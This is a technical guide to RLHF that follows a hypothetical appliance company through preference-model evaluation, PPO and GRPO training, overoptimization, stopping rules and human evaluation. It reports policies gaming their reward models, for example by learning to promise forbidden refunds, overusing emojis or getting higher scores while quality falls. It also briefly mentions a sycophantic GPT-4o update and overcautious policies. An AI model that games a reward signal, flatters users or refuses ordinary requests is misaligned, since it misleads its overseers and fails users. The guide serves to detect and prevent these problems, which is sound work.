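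Next, the company should vary *n*. It can draw 64 answers per prompt, then have raters compare the preference model's top choice from the first 4, the first 16 and all 64 with ordinary answers. The preference model's score will rise with *n*. If raters' preference for the chosen answers levels off or falls as the score rises, the company has found overoptimization before paying for a policy run.

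Counting features of the selected answers takes even less work than collecting preferences, and often reveals more. If 20% of ordinary answers contain a forbidden refund promise and 35% of the selected ones do, the preference model is favouring the promise, whatever its accuracy. The same comparison works for length, emojis and replies in the wrong language.

Best-of-*n* still puts only mild optimization pressure on the preference model. Choosing the best of *n* answers shifts their distribution by a KL divergence of at most ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 1.8 for 16 answers and 3.2 for 64. Policy training often goes well beyond that. Training can also make the policy frequently give answers that the starting model would almost never write, and a best-of-64 test won't show how the preference model scores them.

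### Does accuracy predict the trained policy?

A preference model's accuracy predicts its best-of-n results fairly well. Malik and colleagues used 113 preference models to choose among 16 answers from a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, on seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following. The correlation between a preference model's *RewardBench 2* score and the quality of the answers it chose was 0.87. They picked a fairly weak model to write the answers because stronger ones got so many right that the choice hardly mattered.

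They then trained the same Tülu model against 17 of the preference models using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Five of them show the pattern. Guessing scores 25% on most of the benchmark, since each question has one right answer and three wrong ones. Before PPO, the model averaged 54.1 on the final tests.

| Preference model | *RewardBench 2* score | Best-of-16 result | Policy after PPO |
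|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tülu, high score | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Built on Tülu, middling score | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Built on Tülu, low score | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Built on Tülu, lowest score | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 Instruct, highest score | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

Very bad preference models trained bad policies, but among the decent ones built on Tülu, an 18-point difference in benchmark score made almost no difference to the policy. The preference model with the highest score also chose the best answers in the best-of-16 test, yet it hardly improved the policy. It started from a different fine-tuned model than the policy did, although both descend from the same Llama base model. Preference models trained on different prompts from those used in PPO also did worse than their scores suggested.

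Across all 17 models, the benchmark score and the policy's result have a correlation of about 0.7. Among the 14 that scored at least 45, the correlation is about −0.7. A team choosing among those 14 by benchmark score alone would have tended to pick preference models that produced worse policies, mainly because the top scorers came from a different lineage from the policy. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for RLHF. They advise teams to copy the recipe of a high-scoring preference model instead of downloading the model. For the appliance company, that means building the preference model from the same model as the policy where it can.

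Test scores may be a weaker guide even to best-of-n results where answers are a matter of taste. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well preference models fit individual users, found that its scores had rank correlations of only 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results. Two older kinds of personalised test had even weaker correlations.

Language models that act as judges show a similar gap. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, compared judges that reason before choosing the better of two stories with judges that answer immediately. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size. They then used both kinds in online DPO, in which the judge labels fresh pairs from the policy as it trains. In seven of eight matched settings, the judges that answered immediately produced the better policy at its peak. The average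 advantage was 126 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. In a separate test, a reasoning judge saved partway through training, at 79.2% accuracy, trained a better policy than the finished version at 82.3%.

This result calls for some caution because another language model decided which stories were better, and it also answered immediately. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different model to compare stories from two of the settings, it preferred those from the policies trained by the immediate judges in only 42 of 80 cases. In one setting, 94% of the sampled stories from the policy rated better began with the same line, which few human readers would consider an improvement.

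If a judge writes out its reasoning, it may help to check that as well as its verdicts. *R-Align* (2026) found that the accuracy of such judges' verdicts on one benchmark had a correlation of 0.37 with the quality of the policies they trained, while a score that also took their reasoning into account reached 0.95. The verdict accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, though, and any correlation is hard to see in such a narrow range. Still, reading the reasoning on 50 pairs takes little time, and a judge that picks the right kettle reply because it "sounds friendlier" could pick the wrong one when the worse reply is friendlier.

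### Scores that are too close together

A preference model can rank every pair correctly and still be poor for training a policy, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves. The training algorithm makes an answer more likely when it scores above the policy's average for that prompt, and the effect grows with the difference. If all the answers the policy is likely to write have nearly the same score, training barely changes the policy, even if the scores rank those answers perfectly.

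The measure of this is reward variance, the variance of the scores across the policy's own answers to a prompt. The theorem says that the time training needs to raise average quality by a fixed amount is at least

$$T \geq \frac{c}{V^{1/3}}$$

where *V* is the average reward variance at the start and *c* depends on the model and the training settings. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. The same limit applies to the preference model's own score and to true quality.

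Accuracy does not appear in this formula. The researchers proved that, in a simplified setting, training against a perfectly accurate preference model can take arbitrarily long to improve the policy, while training against one that ranks nearly every pair wrongly can improve it quickly. This happens when the inaccurate model scores one excellent answer far above all the others, so the policy quickly learns to produce that answer and the wrong order of the rest hardly matters.

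Multiplying all the scores by ten would raise the variance, so Razin and colleagues put their preference models on a common scale before comparing them. The variance then depends on how much of its range a preference model uses on answers the policy actually writes. A preference model might separate gibberish from proper sentences by ten points but two plausible replies about a kettle by only 0.02. Because different policies write different answers, a preference model that works well for training one policy may give another almost nothing to learn from.

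In their main experiment, the researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, using a strong existing preference model as a stand-in for human judgement. They built five new preference models using different shares of on-policy pairs, and a sixth that reproduced the stand-in's rankings perfectly but gave scores that were closer together. The policy improved more slowly with the sixth than with the less accurate models. After one pass through the prompts, the correlation between reward variance and the gain in quality as scored by the stand-in was 0.83. The correlation was −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own answers and −0.51 for accuracy on other models' answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

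These correlations come from a handful of models, one of them built to show the effect, so they don't mean that accuracy is harmful. The advantage of high variance is also limited to early training. In longer runs, the less accurate preference models stopped helping sooner, and true quality could start to fall. In a second experiment with published preference models, training against the one with the highest variance raised its score fastest for every policy, but quality didn't rise with the score because the model ranked responses poorly.

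In the experiment, the preference model trained entirely on the policy's own answers had twice the variance of the one trained entirely on other models' answers (0.63 against 0.31). It was more accurate on the policy's answers (66% against 59%) but less accurate on the other models' answers (63% against 76%), so a team that tested only on an old dataset of other models' answers would have rejected it.

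*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) examines which ranking mistakes harm the policy. If the preference model ranks a refund promise above a better reply, but the promise still scores below the average for the policy's replies, training will make the promise rarer. A mistake can also help. If the starting model often writes "Please contact our service team", an accurate score for that mediocre reply can draw the policy towards it and keep it there for a long time, while an unfairly low score would push the policy towards a better reply.

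They used this to define a revised accuracy that doesn't count a mistake when the worse answer scores below the policy's average. In tests of 13 preference models on four small language models, the revised accuracy usually predicted the policy's improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. No calculation on a fixed set of pairs yet reliably identifies which preference model will train the best policy.

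The company can measure variance in an afternoon by having the starting model write ten answers to each of 200 training prompts, putting the candidate preference models' scores on a common scale, and calculating how much the scores vary within each prompt. Where the scores hardly differ, staff should read the answers. If the answers are equally good, the model can't learn anything from that prompt. If one breaks the returns policy, the preference model has failed to score it lower. Nie and colleagues found that variance also identified difficult prompts better than low average scores did. Long conversations scored low regardless of the quality of the replies, and choosing prompts by average score selected four times too many prompts about roleplay and romance.

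### The gate: when to start policy training

None of these studies gives a universal pass mark, so the company has to set its own before it sees the results. It might require the following:

- On the newest batch, the model is clearly more accurate on unanimous labels than a rule that always picks the longer answer.
- It gets at least 97 of 100 refund traps right, and staff can explain each failure.
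- People prefer its best-of-16 choices to ordinary answers at least 60% of the time.
- Forbidden promises are no more common among those choices than among ordinary answers.
- Its scores separate good and bad replies from the model the company is about to train.

The last three matter more than another point or two of accuracy. In the Allen Institute's PPO experiments, preference models of the right lineage produced almost equally good policies once they passed a modest level of accuracy. Delaying the project for weeks to raise accuracy from 72% to 74% would therefore probably be a poor use of the budget.

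When the model fails, the type of failure usually shows whether the company needs more labels:

| Result | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate on old pairs, near chance on the newest | The answers in the training data are out of date | Label pairs from the current model and retrain |
| Raters themselves prefer the refund promise | Unclear instructions or a shared mistake | Revise the instructions and relabel the affected pairs |
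| Raters choose correctly, but the model fails the traps | Too few pairs in which the rules decide the winner | Collect more such pairs |
| Selected answers score higher, but people don't prefer them | The model relies on length, tone or another shortcut | Find the shortcut and label pairs that contradict it |
| Scores barely differ, although people see clear differences | The model hasn't learned to judge this policy's answers | Label more on-policy pairs, or start from the policy's own lineage |
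| Predictions are too confident by a constant factor | The scores are on the wrong scale | Rescale them, with no new labels |

If two preference models pass and the company can't choose between them, it should train a small policy briefly against each and have people compare the results. This costs more than any other test in this stage, but it measures directly what the others are meant to predict. The company should also withhold a third of its trap pairs from the people repairing the preference model. Otherwise they will add training pairs that resemble the traps until the model passes, and the company won't know whether the model has learned the returns policy or only how to handle those traps.

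## Training the policy and deciding when to stop

The appliance company's preference model has passed its evaluation, so the company can start training the policy against it. During a run, the policy's scores can rise for days while it gets worse at helping customers. The company has to decide how strongly to optimize the policy against the preference model, and it needs a way to notice when it has optimized too much.

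### The objective

Policy training tries to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{score}(x, y)\big] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The first term is the average score the preference model gives the policy's answers *y* to the training prompts *x*. The second is the KL divergence from the starting model π₀, multiplied by a coefficient λ that the team chooses. To estimate the divergence, the software averages ln(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) over answers the policy has just written. For an answer that has become 150 times more likely, this logarithm is about 5. With λ at 0.05, a KL of 10 subtracts half a point from the score.

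If training ran to completion, it would multiply each answer's original probability by e^(score/λ) and rescale. That is the formula behind the earlier refund example, with β equal to 1/λ, and the λ in DPO plays the same role. Suppose 20% of the starting model's answers offer the kettle customer a replacement, which adds one point to the score, and 20% promise the forbidden refund, which adds half a point. Taking each habit on its own, the formula gives:

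| λ | Answers offering a replacement | Answers promising a refund |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 23% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 40% |
| 0.25 | 93% | 65% |
| 0.05 | over 99% | over 99% |

With λ at 5, the company pays for a run that barely changes the policy. With λ at 0.05, the policy adopts any behaviour the preference model scores even slightly higher. No value in between produces the replacement without some increase in refund promises, because the penalty applies equally to good and bad changes.

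Real runs usually stop well short of this endpoint, so λ often matters less than the table suggests. Bai and colleagues set it to 0.001. The KL in their runs was typically below 100, so the penalty took less than 0.1 points off the score, and they suspected they could have done without it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that raising the penalty worked like stopping early. True quality depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, and the penalty made it stop moving sooner. They warned that this might depend on their training settings, and Lambert writes that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given distance. Either way, a team that sets a penalty still has to decide when to stop.

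When the KL penalty is too weak for the preference model, the total objective can be high even though the policy writes badly. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) report two such runs in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, which reproduced OpenAI's summarization project with λ at 0.05. In these runs, with a 1-billion-parameter policy, the KL reached about 50 and 85. The penalty subtracted 2.5 and 4.25 points, yet the total objective was still higher than normal. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred these policies' summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time, and some of the summaries ran their words together without spaces. The preference models of that size were already poor, predicting only 63% of held-out labels correctly.

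### Rejection sampling first

Before trying reinforcement learning, the company should fine-tune the model on its own best answers, a method called rejection sampling. The company takes the best-of-16 answer to each training prompt and fine-tunes the starting model on these answers, using the same code as for SFT. Lambert notes that little has been published about the details, such as which prompts to use.

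In Meta's version, described by Nie and colleagues, the team picked a suitable model from a pool for each prompt, had it write several answers, and kept the best one only if its score passed a threshold. The product ran on a 70-billion-parameter model, but the pool included 405-billion-parameter models, so the smaller model could learn from answers it might not have written itself. The team rebuilt the dataset from recent traffic for every new version. However, a fixed threshold could remove many long conversations, because Meta's preference model tended to give them low scores.

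The main advantage of rejection sampling is that people can read the training data before the model is trained on it. If a third of the selected answers promise refunds, someone can notice and fix the preference model first. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates such answers during the run and learns from them immediately.

Best-of-*n* selection also keeps the answers close to the starting model, at a KL of about 1.8 for 16 answers. The formula given earlier for this distance is easy to derive. Let *u* be the share of the model's possible answers that score below the selected one. For an ordinary answer, *u* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of *n*, its density is *n u*^(*n*−1), and the KL is the average logarithm of that density:

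$$\ln n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\ln u] = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The last step uses the fact that ln *u* averages −1/*n* for the best of *n* answers. Reaching a KL of 10 would take around 60,000 answers per prompt, the most that Gao and colleagues tried. Fine-tuning on the selected answers only approximates the best-of-*n* distribution, and several passes over them can move the model further from its starting point, so the company should still measure the KL afterwards.

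Rejection sampling may well be enough. Bai and colleagues estimated, very roughly, that their final RLHF policies did as well as or better than choosing the best of 64 answers from a model without RLHF. Generating 64 answers for every customer would be slow and expensive, but a company can get part of the benefit by fine-tuning the model once on answers chosen this way. If people already prefer the fine-tuned model by a comfortable margin, reinforcement learning is worth its extra cost only if it improves enough on that model.

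### PPO, step by step

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the algorithm that most early RLHF projects used. One round goes like this:

1. The policy writes an answer to each prompt in a batch.
2. The preference model scores every finished answer.
3. The software compares the policy's probability for each token with the starting model's. Each token's reward is −λ times the logarithm of that ratio, and the last token also receives the preference score.
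4. Another network, the value model, estimates at each token how much reward is still to come. The advantage *A* measures how much better or worse things turned out than it predicted.
5. The algorithm makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.
6. After a few updates on the same batch, the policy writes new answers and the round starts again.

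The value model helps assign credit to particular parts of an answer. If replies containing "full refund" tend to score badly, the model's estimate drops when those words appear, so training mostly makes those words rarer and has little effect on an apology that comes before them.

PPO limits the size of each change by maximising

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

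where ρ is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the answer. With ε at 0.2, the usual choice, a token with a positive advantage gets no further push once it has become 20% more likely. This protects against wild updates based on old answers. It doesn't limit the total distance from the starting model, because the next batch starts from the new probabilities.

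Huang and colleagues used batches of 512 summaries, made four updates on each batch, and ran until the policy had written a million summaries. They started the value model as a copy of the preference model. PPO involves four models: the policy, the value model, the preference model and the frozen starting model. Fitting them all in memory may be the hardest part for a small company.

### GRPO and the choice of algorithm

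Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) removes the value model. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. If four replies about the kettle score 1.5, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.5, the average is 1.0 and the advantages are about 1.4, 0.3, −0.3 and −1.4. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. The update uses the same clipping as PPO.

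Dividing by the standard deviation can give too much weight to prompts whose replies the preference model can barely tell apart. Four replies that score 1.015, 1.011, 1.009 and 1.005 get exactly the same advantages as the four above, so their prompt affects the policy as strongly as one with clear differences. The company can leave out the division or drop such prompts.

Meta's variant also adds a KL penalty, but measures it against a moving average of the initial and intermediate policies. Because this average changes during training, the penalty limits the policy's rate of change more than its final distance from the initial policy.

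Meta had previously used online DPO, with its preference model labelling the policy's new answers. In an A/B test of two models trained from the same checkpoint on the same data, GRPO raised engagement breadth, a measure of how many people engage, by 1.52% over online DPO. Nie and colleagues think this is because GRPO uses the scores of all the answers.

The choice of prompts made a bigger difference. Meta trained the same checkpoint twice, once on conversations with its latest model and once on conversations with older versions. The newer prompts raised breadth by 1.6% and engagement depth, the amount of engagement per engaged person, by 10.6%. Meta trained only the final reply to a fixed conversation, so the earlier turns came from whichever model was live at the time. A company choosing between algorithms should probably take the one its engineers can run reliably and use the time saved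 to collect recent prompts.

### How overoptimization develops

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy can be optimized against a preference model before its real quality falls. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" preference model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller preference models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs labelled by the gold model. They then optimized policies against the smaller models and tracked the policies' scores from the gold model.

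With *d* as the square root of the KL, the gain in gold score followed two formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

*a* describes the early improvement and *b* describes how quickly the preference model's errors reduce it. Each method has its own values of *a* and *b*. Under the first formula, the gain peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) and falls to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL. Under the second, it falls to zero at 7.4 times the KL of the peak. The small preference model's own score keeps rising long after the gold score has started to fall.

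Random error in the scores can't explain the fall. Suppose each score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Then each extra point of score still brings half a point of quality on average, however high the score goes. A decline in quality therefore means that the preference model is systematically wrong about the answers that training favours. This is why Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting. An overfitted model does worse on new examples of the same task, whereas an overoptimized policy may still get very high scores from the preference model on new prompts, but those scores are a faulty measure of quality.

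Larger preference models allowed quality to peak higher. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, preference models of every size barely beat chance, and optimizing against them achieved little. Larger policies gained less from training but overoptimized at almost the same KL as small ones. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-*n* to reach the same quality, so a KL distance that is safe for one method can't be assumed safe for the other. DPO also overoptimizes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the formula for reinforcement learning to results from DPO and similar methods, and found that correcting for length didn't prevent the decline.

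A more recent result connects the safe distance to the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the improvement that *M* comparisons can support at a KL of *K*. Leaving out constants, it is

$$\text{gain} \propto \sqrt{\min(\ln M,\ K)}$$

Once *K* exceeds about ln *M*, the data can't support any more improvement, and further optimization only adds risk. Going from 10,000 pairs to 100,000 raises ln *M* by 2.3, so a company that buys ten times as much data can optimize only slightly further.

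To test this, Aouad and colleagues trained preference models on between 600 and 300,000 labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold model, then found the highest gold score each could reach by selecting among up to 8,192 answers. The predicted curve fitted very well, though a plain logarithm of *M* did almost as well for the smallest model. They didn't use human labels or train a policy. Since reinforcement learning uses KL less efficiently than selecting among answers does, the company shouldn't stop its PPO run at a KL of 9 just because ln 10,000 is 9.2.

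### Training against one preference model and watching another

These curves come from experiments in which the researchers could look up the true quality. A product team can't, but Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used a simple substitute. They split their comparisons in half, trained a separate preference model on each half, then trained policies against one model and used the other only to score the results.

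The two preference models' scores agreed closely at first. After about 150,000 training samples they diverged, and the model used for training gave the higher scores because the policy had started to exploit errors that the other model didn't share. Larger preference models were more robust. When small policies trained against equally small preference models, the largest preference model eventually gave the results low scores.

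The method transfers to other projects much better than the figure of 150,000, which isn't a recommended run length. That figure depends on the learning rate, the data and the preference model, and it comes from an experiment where the policies could write at most 32 tokens per answer.

The main weakness of comparing scores from two preference models, each trained on half the data, is that both models may make the same mistakes. If raters in both halves liked replies that wrongly promised a refund, the two scores will rise together, and only people who know the refund rules can catch the error.

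Anthropic also had crowdworkers compare versions of its later policies, and the improvement was considerably smaller than the preference model had predicted. Much of the discrepancy arose because the policy in training added one reply to a conversation that other models had written, while the crowdworkers held whole conversations with it.

If the appliance company splits its 10,000 pairs in half, each preference model gets only 5,000. It could use these two models for a trial run, note the KL at which their scores separate, and then train the final preference model on all the pairs. With the same algorithm and settings, the final run can probably reach at least that KL, since its preference model was trained on twice as much data.

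### Meta's version 12

Meta's eleventh version raised engagement breadth by 4.47% and depth by 18.2% over its predecessor. For the twelfth, the team pushed reinforcement learning harder. This produced the 70.7% win rate on user traffic mentioned earlier, while successful versions had typically scored between 50% and 65%. On internal traffic, which came from conversations with Meta's staff and contractors, the win rate fell to 43.7%, so by that measure the new version was worse than the old one.

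The A/B test results were more consistent with the internal figure, since breadth barely rose and depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that the policy had overfitted to the user traffic used to train the preference model. The spike in emoji use probably wasn't the whole problem, since version 11 also had one and did well.

The team then decided to treat a wide gap between the two win rates as a warning and to keep the preference model's win rate below 65%, ideally at 60%. Versions 13 to 15 followed these rules and engagement improved again, with version 14 gaining 8.8% in breadth and 11.2% in depth. But the team had also changed its rating guidelines and training data, so the improvement can't be attributed to the limit alone.

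Another company shouldn't copy the 65% limit. It is based on one failure, at 70.7%, among eight launched versions, and the same paper elsewhere gives the limit as 70%. A win rate also depends on which model the policy is compared with. Meta compared each version with a predecessor that had already been improved over many rounds, but a company's first trained policy might beat an untuned starting model 80% of the time simply because it is much better.

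Win rate is also a flawed measure because it ignores the size of each win. Suppose the new policy's answers are identical to the old ones except for a friendly closing line that adds 0.1 points to the preference model's score. The new policy's win rate will be 100%, although a 0.1-point difference implies that people would prefer the new answer only 52.5% of the time. Two preference models of similar accuracy can therefore give very different win rates for the same policy.

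The company can find its own limit by saving several checkpoints from a run and having people compare each with the starting model. If the win rate rises from 60% to 75% when the preference model judges but stays at 58% when people judge, the company knows roughly where its preference model stops being useful. The warning about diverging win rates needs less adjustment because the company only needs two sets of prompts, one like its training data and one from another source, such as questions its support staff have written.

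### Bugs, badly chosen prompts and copied style

Some runs fail because of implementation mistakes. Huang and colleagues list more than 20 details that affect PPO, and several are easy to get wrong without causing an error message. Many programs use the same special token to end an answer and to pad short texts to equal length. If SFT ignores all the padding, it also ignores the token that ends each answer, and the model never learns to stop. Another mistake is to leave on dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. The same token then gets a different probability each time, which makes both the KL and the ratio ρ unreliable.

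A simple check catches some of these bugs. Before the first update, the policy is an exact copy of the starting model, so the KL should be zero and every ρ should be 1, apart from rounding. If they aren't, the company should find out why before continuing the run.

The preference model's score is also meaningful only at the end of a complete answer, because it was trained to score only there. Huang and colleagues gave a fixed score of −1 to any summary that hadn't ended within the limit, which discouraged the policy from rambling. The right value depends on the scale of the scores. If ordinary replies in a difficult conversation score −2, a fixed score of −1 rewards the policy for never finishing.

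In Meta's live product, the model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the token limit. The team used answer length to find the prompts that triggered these loops and added a penalty for long replies during reinforcement learning. It also excluded the end marker from the DPO losses, probably because DPO can otherwise make the marker less likely when it lowers the probability of a rejected answer. Together these changes cut the rate of loops in live traffic by 57.8%.

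Another easy mistake is to choose prompts by low average score, which gave Meta too many roleplay and romance prompts. The Bradley-Terry loss only compares answers to the same prompt. Adding five points to every answer about dishwashers wouldn't change the loss, so a low average may reflect only the topic. Nie and colleagues instead favoured prompts with widely varying scores. These are also the prompts the policy can learn from under GRPO, since answers with equal scores all have an advantage of zero. Staff should still read a sample, because a wide spread can mean that the preference model is rewarding one reply for something silly.

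The policy can also pick up style from its prompts. To stop reinforcement learning from adding emojis, Meta's team removed them all from the text before the preference model scored it. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The researchers attribute this to the conversation history, because language models tend to copy the style of earlier turns and training can amplify this tendency. The preference model may also have contributed. If it favours enthusiastic wording, the policy may become more enthusiastic and use more emojis as a side effect.

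Meta fixed this with a program that removed overused phrases and repaired broken formatting in both the SFT data and the reinforcement learning prompts, which reduced repetitive phrases in live traffic by 60%. If the appliance company's old chat logs are full of "So sorry to hear that!", it should thin those out before training, even if the phrase doesn't affect its preference model's scores.

### What to log, and a rule for stopping

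At regular checkpoints, the company should record:

- **Score and KL together.** Bai and colleagues found that the score rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL for much of training, so doubling the gain takes about four times the KL. If the KL shoots up while the score barely moves, there may be a bug.
- **Scores for each type of prompt**, next to the range of scores in the preference data. In Anthropic's overcautious policies, scores on harmful requests had climbed to the very top of that range, where the preference model had little data, while scores on ordinary requests were still well inside it.
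- **The score from a second preference model** that plays no part in training.
- **Counts of visible habits**, such as answer length, answers that hit the token limit, emojis, stock phrases, replies in the wrong language and forbidden refund promises.
- **Answers to the same 30 prompts**, which someone actually reads. Nobody needs statistics to spot words without spaces.

The decision to stop training should depend on something the policy wasn't trained to improve. Good training metrics aren't a reason to continue. Lambert points out in *Lecture 9* that metrics looked healthy during the run that produced OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update.

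*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes evaluating the policy regularly on a held-out test, stopping after two consecutive declines, and keeping the best checkpoint. In the paper's simulation, 60% of RLHF runs reached a peak and then got worse. The rule caught 99% of these, and 98% of the runs it stopped were in decline. Stopping when the training loss levelled off caught only 38%, because the loss levelled off at about the same time in good and bad runs. The researchers had built the simulated curves to behave this way, so the results illustrate the reasoning but don't show how well the rule works on real runs.

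Real evaluations are noisier than the rule allows for. If quality had levelled off and six checkpoint results differed only by chance, they would still include two consecutive declines about half the time. Stopping a run that has levelled off does little harm, but noise could also lead the company to stop one that is slowly improving. The company can reduce the noise by using the same prompts at every checkpoint, and save the full training state so that it can resume a run it stopped too soon.

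The appliance company could reasonably plan six checkpoints. At each one, raters compare the policy's answers to 300 development prompts with the starting model's, without knowing which model wrote which answer. The company stops the run if the policy's win rate falls twice in a row, or if refund promises are clearly more common at any checkpoint than they were at the start, regardless of which answers the raters prefer. If the two preference models' scores diverge, the company runs the next human comparison early. After the run, it keeps the checkpoint with the best win rate among those that follow the refund rules and tests it on prompts that weren't used to choose it, since the best of six noisy results is partly due to luck.

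## Evaluating the policy before users see it

The appliance company now has one checkpoint from its training run. The checkpoint's preference score is well above the starting model's, but training would have raised the score whether the policy learned to offer replacements or only to use phrases the preference model scores too highly.

The company needs checks that weren't used in training. Blind comparisons show which model's answers people prefer. A language model is a less reliable judge than people, but it can judge thousands of answers overnight. Benchmarks can show that the policy has lost a skill nobody was monitoring, and counts of particular behaviours reveal changes that barely affect a win rate. Safety testers look for the policy's worst answers. Experts who talk to the model may notice a problem that no test covers.

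### A fair comparison by people

When Meta compared a new version with the previous one before launch, raters chatted with both at once and chose the better of the two replies at every turn. The software then continued the conversation with one of the replies at random, regardless of which the rater had preferred. Nie and colleagues chose the reply at random so that the conversation history wouldn't favour either model. If the preferred reply always continued the chat, the model whose replies were preferred in the first few turns would soon be copying its own style from the history.

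The random choice also makes the conversation less realistic. If the old model promises a refund and the software picks that reply, the new model has to continue from a promise it didn't make. The company should therefore also have raters hold some whole conversations with a single model and rate each conversation. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (2022), a study of four chatbots, found that rating scales detected more differences than side-by-side comparison for most of the qualities it measured.

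Small differences in the set-up can change the result. Both models need the same instructions, the same access to order data and the same delay before a reply appears, as well as suitable sampling settings. In Anthropic's 2022 project, the gaps between models were smaller than in an earlier study. Bai and colleagues thought this was mainly because they had stopped restricting the models to their most likely words, though their raters had also changed. Some raters should be people who supplied no training labels, since the preference model already reflects the preferences of those who did.

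The company should compare the policy with both its prompted baseline and the starting model. It could also compare the policy's replies with ones written by its own support staff. Anthropic's crowdworkers preferred its final assistant's replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, though Bai and colleagues advised treating this result with caution.

Before launch, Meta's raters preferred each new version to the previous one in 50.2% to 52.5% of comparisons. The preference model's estimates of the same win rates were 53.6% to 57.6%, which made the improvement look much larger.

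Some of this gap may come from noisy raters. The most favourable estimate for Anthropic's crowdworkers suggested that a single label matched the majority view only 75.5% of the time. At that rate, a true win rate of 57.6% would be measured as about 54%. The preference model also counts every lead, however small, as a full win. Overoptimization could account for the rest, but these figures can't separate the causes.

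Meta's comparisons with GPT-4o, a fixed opponent, offer a rough check on the human results. Version 3 won 37.4% of those comparisons and version 7 won 46.2%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, version 7 would therefore beat version 3 about 59% of the time. Spread evenly over four updates, that is a win rate of about 52.3% per update, which fits what the raters reported. The preference model's figures would imply a win rate of between 64% and 77% over the same four updates. A fixed opponent is worth keeping because a team that only compares neighbouring versions can't easily tell whether its small gains are adding up.

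### How many comparisons it takes

A win rate of 50.2% could easily be a tie. To work out how many comparisons it needs, the company has to choose two error rates, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains for language model tests. The significance level is the chance of reporting a difference when there is none, usually 5%. Power is the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size, usually 80%. If δ is the distance of the true win rate from 50%, the number of independent comparisons is roughly

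$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.25}{\delta^2}$$

where 1.96 comes from the significance level, 0.84 from the power and 0.25 from the variance of a coin toss.

| True win rate | Independent comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | about 200 |
| 55% | about 780 |
| 52.5% | about 3,100 |
| 50.2% | about 490,000 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many comparisons. With 300 comparisons at each training checkpoint, the company could reliably detect only a win rate of about 58%, which was enough to spot a bad run but not to confirm a modest improvement.

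With labels as noisy as in the example above, a true 55% looks like 52.5%, so the company needs about 3,000 labels instead of 780. Having three people label each pair would cut the number of pairs to about 1,600 but take 4,800 labels, so the money is better spent on new prompts.

The formula also assumes that the improvement is equally large on every prompt. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) points out that in real preference data, the difference between two models varies from prompt to prompt. Suppose the new policy wins 75% of comparisons about warranties, which make up a tenth of the traffic, and ties on everything else. Its overall win rate is 52.5%, and a random sample would need 3,100 comparisons to detect the improvement. On warranty questions alone, about 30 would be enough. The company should therefore run a separate comparison on the topics it was trying to improve,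 and use the random sample to check whether anything else got worse.

As with the preference model's test pairs, several turns from one conversation count for less than the same number from different conversations. A rater who dislikes one model's brisk tone, for example, may vote against it four times. The usual correction, as *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) describes it, is to divide the number of comparisons by the design effect:

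$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

Here *m* is the number of comparisons in each conversation, and ρ is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between conversations. With four turns per conversation and ρ at 0.3, the design effect is 1.9, so 780 comparisons carry as much information as about 410 independent ones. The company would need roughly 1,480 comparisons, from 370 conversations.

Comparisons also cluster by rater. If 20 people judge 39 comparisons each, even a ρ of 0.05 gives a design effect of 2.9. Spreading the same number of labels over more raters would give a more precise estimate.

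The company also has to decide how to combine the results from individual turns. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022) tried both averaging over all turns and picking one winner per conversation. A model that usually wins narrowly but occasionally loses a whole conversation badly could win by one method and lose by the other, so the company should choose a method before it sees the results.

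### Language models as judges

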